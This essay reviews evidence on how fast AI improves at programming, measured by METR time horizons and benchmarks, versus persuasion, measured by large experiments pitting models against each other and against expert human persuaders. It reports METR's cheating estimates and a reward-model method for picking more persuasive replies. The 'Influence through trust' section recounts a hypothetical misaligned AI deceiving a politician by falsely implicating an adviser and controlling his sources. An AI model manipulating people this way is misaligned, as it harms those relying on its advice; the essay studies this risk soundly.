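The best-known record of progress in programming uses task length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful human times, a kind of average in which one very slow person counts for less. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

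chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^a)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a steepness of 1 would have a 67% chance of success on a 1-hour task and a 33% chance on a 4-hour one. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

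GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons doubled roughly every seven months. Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's 2026 revision that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, or double every 3.6 months. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

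Trustworthy figures for newer models are hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above that length are unreliable. Cheating added to the uncertainty. According to *METR Benchmarking*, METR got three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of them robust.

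Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, and the number of months between doublings doesn't change.

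Even so, one doubling of a time horizon may not represent as much progress as another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but do get harder beyond that. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

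Lewis's deeper objection is that a fairly straight line of raw scores and a steeply rising curve of hours describe the same results on METR's tasks, because each extra 6 percentage points of score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Lewis suggests that the hours curve upward because people need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. If hours were the true scale of ability, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which I doubt anyone believes.

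Ordinary benchmarks also show quick gains. On Aider Polyglot, a set of difficult programming problems, Epoch AI lists 23.1% for GPT-4o in August 2024 and 84.9% for o3-pro in June 2025. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro was about as fast. Both scores have little room left to rise, so a small gain next year wouldn't be evidence that AI's progress at programming had slowed.

### Why persuasion has no time horizon

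METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, using weaker data, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Persuasion is harder to measure this way. METR doesn't count work that splits easily into separate pieces as one long task, so talking to a thousand voters in turn would count as a quarter-hour task done a thousand times. But running an election campaign is a single task that takes a year or more. And if nobody can persuade a listener, however long they talk, there is no human time to record.

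In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026; summarised from press coverage in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on the design tasks, the newest models had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

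A skill that depends on judgement improved noticeably in a year but still trailed programming. Nobody can say how many doublings separate those two grades, so we can't tell from them whether judgement is improving more slowly or just started further behind.

### Work that someone actually wants done

Progress in programming looks less impressive when measured by real-world results. METR found that early-2025 models made experienced developers 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. Extrapolation to September 2026 implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length OpenAI found in its own work and 177 times the length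 Google found, which would put the real figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The contrast probably overstates the gap. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from Epoch's capabilities index because METR had no direct measurement, and some of the tasks that staff give a model may be impossible for anyone. But even a much smaller gap would matter. If AI performs this much worse at programming in a real office than on a benchmark, we should compare programming and persuasion using the same kind of test, rather than comparing programming scores from benchmarks with persuasion results from real elections.

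The Remote Labor Index lies somewhere in between. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice the figure it reported for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

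That is a gain of 38.8 points, or about four doublings in 13 months, though the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects. The speed counts against any version of the feedback argument in which AI improves quickly only where a computer can grade the work. But a freelance project ends in a finished product, which a judge can compare with the professional's version. This makes it much easier to assess than whether someone has changed their mind, which is in turn easier to assess than a political strategy.

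### How much room persuasion has

A listener who already rates their support for a policy at 80 out of 100 can move up by only 20 points. If half of a persuader's listeners start at 80 and half at 40, even a perfect persuader can't average more than 40 points, and a real one will average far less because some people won't change their minds. As models approach the limit, the gains in their scores have to shrink, regardless of how their skill is changing. Programming tests have ceilings too, but developers can write harder tests. To make a persuasion test harder, researchers have to find more stubborn listeners or questions on which opinions are more settled, and then they can't compare the results directly with earlier ones.

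The best human persuaders may be quite close to the average. Suppose that an average person shifts listeners' opinions by 6 points, the best person by 8, and last year's model by 5.5. A gain of 3 points would take the model from below average to better than everyone. If the best programmers are ten times as productive as average ones, a model that started near the average could double its output and still be far below the best. Experiments are needed to measure how much human persuaders differ, but if the range is narrow, calling a model "superhuman" at persuasion is less alarming than calling it "superhuman" at chess.

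Persuading others has helped humans survive and have children for a very long time, whereas proving theorems has not. Evolution may therefore have left people closer to the limit of possible skill in persuasion than in mathematics.

### Whether great persuaders exist

Some people doubt that extraordinary persuasive or political talent exists at all. Someone argued online that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that it is hard to find anyone who did it repeatedly in different political systems, so perhaps they were just the right person at the right moment. The same person argued that hypnosis mostly works on people who want it to, and that salespeople need some skill, but past a fairly low bar their success depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

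Another part of the argument is that activities differ in how much skill they allow. Noughts and crosses allows very little, medicine and law allow more, and in chess and mathematics a few people are far better than everyone else. The activities that allow the most skill tend to have fixed rules, clear measures of success and little noise. Persuasion involves people who react unpredictably and resist, so it may allow little skill. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, lends this some support by arguing that people don't simply accept what prestigious or charismatic figures tell them, and that mass persuasion is very difficult.

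Politicians' win records are weaker evidence about their skill than they look. Suppose a brilliant politician has an 80% chance of winning each contest and an ordinary one has a 50% chance. The brilliant politician would win both of two contests 64% of the time, and the ordinary one 25% of the time. Among 1,000 ordinary politicians, about 250 would have perfect records by luck. With so few contests per career, we would struggle to identify great talent even if it were common. People who believe in political talent can also point to examples such as Lyndon Johnson, whose biographer Robert Caro describes an extraordinary gift for handling other politicians.

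The features that give chess and mathematics high skill ceilings closely resemble Wei's conditions for a verifiable task. People may be mediocre persuaders because they get poor feedback, rather than because there is nothing more to learn. The elite debaters' failure to benefit from coaching fits either explanation. A company that could afford millions of scored conversations might find techniques that no human has had the chance to discover.

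The doubts about AI persuasion also apply more to persuading crowds than to persuading individuals. A politician has to give everyone the same speech, and usually keeps it vague so that nobody objects. An AI could read what each voter has written online and tailor a private conversation to them.

### Influence through trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could be very persuasive without brilliant arguments. In its example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and listens to the AI from then on. Months later, the AI falsely suggests that a trusted adviser is working against the politician. A think-tank report, a remark from the chief of staff and a flood of letters from constituents all seem to confirm this, but the AI has influenced every one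 of them. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

In this story, the AI relies on a record of good advice, control over what the politician reads, and months of contact. It doesn't need to win an argument with a sceptic. Politicians who checked everything would also be slower than rivals who trusted their AI, which would put them at a disadvantage.

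The essay limits its claim to beliefs that are only slightly outside what people would normally accept. An AI couldn't convince the politician that 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario also assumes that the AI is trying to deceive, that there are few safeguards, and that no competing AI is both able and willing to expose the lie. Each of those assumptions could fail, and the scenario is hypothetical rather than a measurement.

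An experiment that gives a model 15 minutes with a stranger can't detect influence that builds up over months, so a low limit on persuasion in these experiments wouldn't rule out such influence. Progress in programming could even add to it. People can check whether an AI's code runs or its budget forecast came true, and if it is right often enough, they may start to believe it about things they can't check, such as which of their colleagues is loyal. The AI could then persuade people more often even if its skill at persuasion hadn't improved.

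## Whether larger and newer models persuade better

If models become more persuasive as they improve generally, larger and newer models should change people's minds more than smaller and older ones. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by giving many models the same persuasive task and measuring the effect on comparable groups of people. Size and newness need to be considered separately because they reflect different parts of training. Larger models use more computing power in pretraining, which improves them without anyone scoring their arguments. Newer models usually also have different post-training, in which developers can reward whatever they are able to score.

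### Early tests with single messages

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five Claude models from three generations. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and then rated their support again. The 56 claims covered subjects on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Three people also wrote arguments for each claim, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus.

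Among both small and large models, each generation persuaded better than the one before. The best, Claude 3 Opus, was statistically indistinguishable from the human writers, who weren't experts. But a new generation of Claude can bring more pretraining, new data and new post-training at once, so we can't tell from the trend which of them helped. Anthropic also tried replacing the human readers with models, but the models' scores didn't match people's well.

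Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested the effect of model size more directly. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of size, so going from 1 to 10 billion parameters helped about as much as going from 10 to 100 billion. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

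The larger models' remaining advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, making it larger does little to improve a short message. The result appeared in the journal PNAS in March 2025, according to Bocconi University, and became the main evidence that persuasion would not improve as steeply as other skills.

OpenAI ran its own tests because its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, listed persuasion as a risk category. In one test, models replied to posts from the ChangeMyView forum, and human raters compared their replies with those of forum users. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, from January 2025, placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentile of human replies. The last two are reasoning models, so heavy training on checkable problems had not made them obviously better at this than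 GPT-4o. However, the raters judged how persuasive a reply looked, which is a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind. In other OpenAI tests, a model tried to talk a second model into handing over money or saying a secret word, but simulated listeners may not react as people do.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, so new models no longer needed a persuasion score. OpenAI said it would manage the risk in other ways, including through its rules against using its models for political campaigning. Most of the later evidence comes from outside the company.

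Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments on AI communicators in general, with 53,977 participants, and found AI about as persuasive as people overall. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, included only experiments that directly compared language models with people, and found seven, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which would be less than half a point on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20.

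When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, their estimate of AI persuasiveness moved from somewhat below human level in 2021 and 2022 to about equal by 2025. Better models could explain the change, but so could the later studies' greater use of conversation. In an analysis that adjusted for format and topic, the GPT-3 family even ranked above the GPT-4 family. But that analysis estimated six coefficients from only twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted noise. Their search ended in May 2025, before the largest experiments came out.

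### What size adds in conversation

A conversation gives a model more chances to use its abilities, since it can find out what someone objects to and respond to that. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, according to a preprint of the study.

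Each model argued for an assigned position over two to ten rounds of messages, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The effects below are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more than the text did. For GPT-4.5, the text's effect was 6.9 points, and a conversation's was 3.6 points larger. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

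To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasive effect (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of about 6.8 points between them.

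Pretraining alone clearly helped, which counts against the idea that a skill can't improve unless models are trained on a score for it. But improving this way takes a lot of compute. Across all the models, including the companies' own, the gain was 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 10.6 points, which the researchers take as the level of the best models, ten times the compute would give about 12.2 points and a hundred times would give about 13.8.

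Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable trend. The estimate was +0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so larger models could be slightly less persuasive or could gain nearly as much as the open models did. In some comparisons, the larger model persuaded less. Grok-3, which used roughly 12 times the compute of GPT-4o by outside estimates, moved people by 9.05 points, while a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.76.

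The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the same comparison more strongly. It says that persuasiveness increases with scale "in both cases", meaning the open models and the companies' models. The estimate for the companies' models is positive, but zero is well inside the published interval. The Science paper, which several of the institute's researchers worked on, is the better source on this point.

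### Post-training can matter more than size

The clearest evidence about post-training comes from two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to have had the same amount of pretraining. OpenAI's August 2024 version had an effect of 8.62 points, about three less than the March 2025 version. When the researchers compared the two directly, they estimated the difference at 3.50 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain 3.50 points from size alone (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 159).

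Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions. If the company wasn't trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive, then persuasion improved as a by-product of training for something else, which makes Altman's forecast easier to believe. But post-training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released at around the same time, used about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o but was 1.25 points less persuasive than the March version.

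We can't tell from the study whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is the kind of post-training that helps, because none of the models it tested was sold as a reasoning model.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training for persuasion deliberately, in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which open Llama models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The second used a reward model built from measured changes of opinion:

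1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations in which people rated their views before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
3. Whenever it was the persuader's turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored them, and the person saw only the reply with the highest score.

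This raised the open models' average effect by 2.32 points, from 7.3. In the preprint, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore match the persuasiveness of a leading company's recent model.

The result is evidence against the premise that persuasion has no usable score. Paying 56,283 people £12 an hour for nine minutes each comes to about £100,000, and the finished reward model can score any number of further replies. The score was accurate enough to pick better arguments on hundreds of issues. Real people then judged the outcome, so we know the persuader wasn't merely exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

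However, the method only chose among replies the persuader could already write, and it didn't change the persuader's parameters. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model might produce larger gains by teaching the persuader new ways to argue, but it would also give the persuader far more opportunity to find replies that score well without persuading anyone.

The gains were much smaller for the companies' models. The reward model made no difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for an average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models tend to write similar replies each time, so the reward model has less to choose from. Ordinary post-training may also have already taught them most of what this reward model could recognise.

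Imitation worked better for Dalmiere and colleagues, who trained a small Llama model on conspiracy texts, though a small model may have had more to gain from such training. In the same experiment, GPT-4, which is far larger but had no special training in persuasion, did no better than a neutral text, so size alone doesn't guarantee an effect.

### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the better results of some models and methods to their use of facts. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and giving as many facts as possible. The instruction to give facts did best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to what the model knew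 about the person added only 0.43 points.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' models. If making more of these claims is what drives persuasion, that helps explain why general improvement carries over to persuasion at all, since recalling relevant facts quickly is useful in almost every task.

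The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When told to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The March 2025 version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

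Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones made a higher proportion of accurate claims. Yet more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model and 13 percentage points worse than for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. Something in how companies train or instruct their models apparently outweighs the benefit of size.

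False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When told to use made-up information, the 405-billion-parameter Llama made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. In Anthropic's 2024 study, however, the most persuasive prompt let models invent facts and sources. Perhaps being free to invent let those models be more specific in a short text, which had little room for a long list of facts.

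Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions, tailoring and training would produce an average persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect would be 26.1 points. Such a system would make about 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in a typical condition.

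### Seven newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on 19,145 Americans. Their first study, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Their second, in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The chatbots argued about two proposals, one to let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to a state's residents and one to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

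The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a control group.

| Model in August, then November | College fees, August | Minimum wage, August | College fees, November | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
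| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Claude came first on both issues in both studies, and Grok 4 came last in every column except one. This ranking doesn't obviously follow general ability. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, which was about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier.

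Refusals don't explain the ranking either, because the chatbots almost always carried out the task. In other comparisons, though, a newer model could seem less persuasive than an older one on extreme topics only because it refused to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models hardly ever agreed to argue for extreme causes, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost anything.

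How persuasive a model was depended heavily on its instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le gave half the chatbots a plain request to persuade and the other half the fact-giving instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. In the second study, the fact-giving instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. They lowered Gemini 3's from 15.9 to 13.6 and nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 with the plain request was about as persuasive as Claude with the fact-giving instructions. GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with the fact-giving instructions in August.

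To find out why, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people changed their views. Urging people to act, for example by calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain request. Rebutting the person's views was associated with smaller changes. These are only correlations. A chatbot may well suggest calling a representative because the person already agrees, and keep rebutting someone because they still disagree.

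This weakens the explanation based on the number of facts, at least for newer models. Perhaps GPT-5 gives enough facts without being asked, and telling it to give more only makes it tedious. Two issues are also a narrow basis for a general rule compared with 707 issues.

### Testing the claim that general gains drive persuasion

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in models' general abilities have substantially increased their power to persuade. They base this largely on a comparison with campaign advertising. An earlier study, which all three also worked on, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the college fees proposal by an average of 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

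This is fairly weak evidence of improvement over time. The video lasted 43 seconds and the chatbots had up to 500 seconds, so the comparison favoured the chatbots regardless of ability. For the minimum wage, a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers had to use a figure from the earlier study. Adjusting it for differences between the two groups of participants reduced it from 9.7 to 5.9 points. If that adjustment alone can remove about 40% of an effect, small differences between separate experiments are not much evidence of progress.

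The raw results don't show newer models persuading better. In the table, the effects on college fees fell for every company between August and November. But Grok 4's effect also fell, from 18.8 to 12.0, even though the same model was tested both times. The experiment's design changed between the two months. In August, all the chatbots argued for the college fees proposal and against the minimum wage increase, whatever the person already thought. In November, each chatbot argued against the person's existing view, so half of the arguments on each issue were new, and nobody started out neutral or in agreement.

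Both studies tested Grok 4, so we can compare the other models with it. The fairest comparison uses only the two arguments that appear in both studies, one for the college fees proposal and one against the minimum wage increase. The table below shows each model's average effect for those two arguments, on a five-point agreement scale, divided by Grok 4's average. The last column shows how much the ratio changed, with a 95% interval.

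| Model in August, then November | August effect | Ratio to Grok 4 | November effect | Ratio to Grok 4 | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 0.607 | 1.25 | 0.834 | 1.48 | +18% (−3% to +44%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 0.540 | 1.11 | 0.686 | 1.22 | +9% (−11% to +35%) |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.543 | 1.12 | 0.670 | 1.19 | +6% (−14% to +31%) |
| Grok 4 both times | 0.486 | 1 | 0.564 | 1 | |

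All three companies' newer models were more persuasive relative to Grok 4 than their older ones, but the uncertainty interval for each company includes the possibility of no change. Combining the three companies' results gives slightly stronger evidence of improvement. On average, their models were 1.159 times as persuasive as Grok 4 in August and 1.294 times as persuasive in November, a gain of about 12%.

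The error in that figure comes from four averages, with relative standard errors of 2.3% for the three older models together, 3.0% for the three newer ones, and 4.5% and 6.8% for Grok 4 in August and November. The square root of the sum of their squares is 9.0%, which gives an interval from −6% to +33%. Most of the uncertainty comes from Grok 4, the basis for comparison, so testing it on more people would have reduced the error more than testing the others on more people.

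The result also depends on how we measure persuasion. If we repeat the calculation with the share of people who took the chatbot's side, the gain is 27%, with an interval from 1% to 60%, which only just excludes zero. The two results probably differ because only the first measure counts people who moved toward the chatbot's side without reaching it, such as from "strongly disagree" to "disagree".

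Both calculations assume that xAI didn't alter Grok 4 between August and November, and that a change of audience affects every model's persuasive effect in the same proportion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, so the comparison with Gemini 3 partly reflects size. With these reservations, the data tentatively suggest that newer models persuade better. They don't show that general ability is the reason, because each new model also had new post-training.

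### How fast this is compared with programming

The older and newer models in the comparison came out about five months apart on average. If persuasive effects grew 12% every five months, they would double in about two and a half years; at 27%, in about 15 months. The extremes of the two intervals range from doubling every seven months to no growth. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months over the longer record, and faster by 2026.

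These doublings don't represent equal amounts of progress, and persuasion has improved less steadily than it appears from the averages. GPT-4o's effect rose by more than a third between August 2024 and March 2025, a rate that would double it in about 17 months, but other new models from early 2025 were less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2023 the best models succeeded at under 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they succeeded at over 40%. The persuasion experiments found no similar rise from near failure to frequent success, partly because even the weaker models could already shift people's views by several points.

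## AI against expert human persuaders

Altman's forecast was about AI overtaking people, so testing it requires giving models and people the same task and similar listeners, rather than comparing models with one another. Early contests used human persuaders who were easy to recruit. Since late 2025, a much larger set of experiments has matched AI against people who had shown they were good at arguing or who argued for a living.

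### Contests with ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received basic demographic facts about the person they were debating. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, which is odds of 1.81 to 1, or 81% better than even (95% interval 26% to 161%).

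Press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* misreported this result as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive than humans". A reader there quoted a fuller account, in which GPT-4 was only as persuasive as people when neither side had the personal facts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was later found to be more persuasive than members of the public, who were amateurs at persuasion but could earn a bonus for doing it well. Listeners answered quiz and forecasting questions for money while a person or the model tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The model was better at steering them towards both, so it raised some listeners' earnings and lowered others'.

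### How the contest with experts worked

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They published their analysis plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out flattering comparisons afterwards.

Three of the experiments used the before-and-after ratings described earlier, on ten British policy proposals such as abolishing the two-child limit on benefits. Human persuaders logged in to a website during a four-hour window so that they were available at the same time as the AI models. When a listener arrived, the software randomly chose a human persuader, an AI persuader or the non-political control chat, so AI couldn't end up with the easier listeners. The pair then alternated messages for two to ten turns, and nobody told the listener whether the partner was a person.

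The experts had time to prepare and good reasons to try hard. They could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours in live conversations, and they could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

The table shows AI's lead over each group. The last column is a rough estimate of each group's own effect compared with the control. The canvassers' figure is the published one, and the others are AI's overall effect of 12.9 points minus its lead over that group.

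| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points | Their own effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online research panel | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 | 6.9 |

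In the first two experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with AI, which could have distorted the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated AI's leads under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive.

### How much human persuaders differ

The elite debaters were only about 3.6 points more persuasive than people recruited at random, and AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. If these groups are a fair sample of human ability, excellent persuaders are only slightly better than ordinary ones, at least in 15 minutes of typing, and a model doesn't have to improve very much to go from ordinary to excellent.

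AI may have surpassed expert human persuaders even before this contest. In the earlier British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o achieved 11.76 points, well above the debaters' 8.3, though the comparison is loose because the issues and listeners were different.

Professional experience seems to have helped less than we might expect. The canvassers had had thousands of conversations, but they did no better than the tournament winners. Perhaps canvassers learn little from each conversation, for the same reasons that the coached debaters struggled to learn from theirs. Or perhaps the skills canvassers use on doorsteps don't help in a chat window.

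Group averages could also hide one or two exceptional persuaders. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or about 53 for each of the 19 canvassers. If individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier cost example, the 95% margin of error on one canvasser's average is more than 5 points either way. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a canvasser who matched AI from one who happened to get receptive listeners.

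### Asking for money

What people say about a policy may not match what they do. In the fourth experiment, listeners talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The task was familiar to the canvassers, whose firm's team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

AI won again, raising donations by 17.2p over the control group in the June version of the paper, compared with 6.4p for the canvassers, a lead of 10.8p. After talking to AI, more people donated, and those who did gave more. The November revision puts the lead at 14.7p and describes AI as more than three times as effective.

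The researchers told Claude to explain what a given donation would achieve rather than pile up facts in general, because earlier work had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically. The AI's success therefore depended partly on people who knew which approach suited the goal.

It is easy to give away a pound you have just received as a bonus. The canvassers' donors had given £36.50 each on average, and this experiment can't show whether the AI or the canvassers would be better at getting donations of that size.

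### Which models did best

The six models in the experiments were released over roughly two years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 462* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Claude also came first in Chen, Kalla and Le's comparison.

A ranking that doesn't show the size of the differences between models is weak evidence about whether newer models are more persuasive, but this one doesn't suggest that they are far ahead. GPT-4o, from 2024, ended up in the same group as GPT-5.4, which is vastly better at programming. Whether a model is among the leaders seems to depend more on which company made it than on when it was released.

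Hackenburg and colleagues also found no meaningful differences between the estimates from their three experiments on attitudes, even though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not exist when the first began and must have been added later. At the rate calculated from METR's 2026 figures, the length of software task that models could handle would have grown almost fourfold over those seven months. Persuasion has less room to grow, so the similar estimates don't prove that the underlying skill failed to improve.

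### Slowing AI down

The coaching described earlier hardly helped the debaters. They could practise against the AI that beat them and read its instructions, but it still led them by 4.1 points. This suggests that the AI was not winning through a trick that people could copy.

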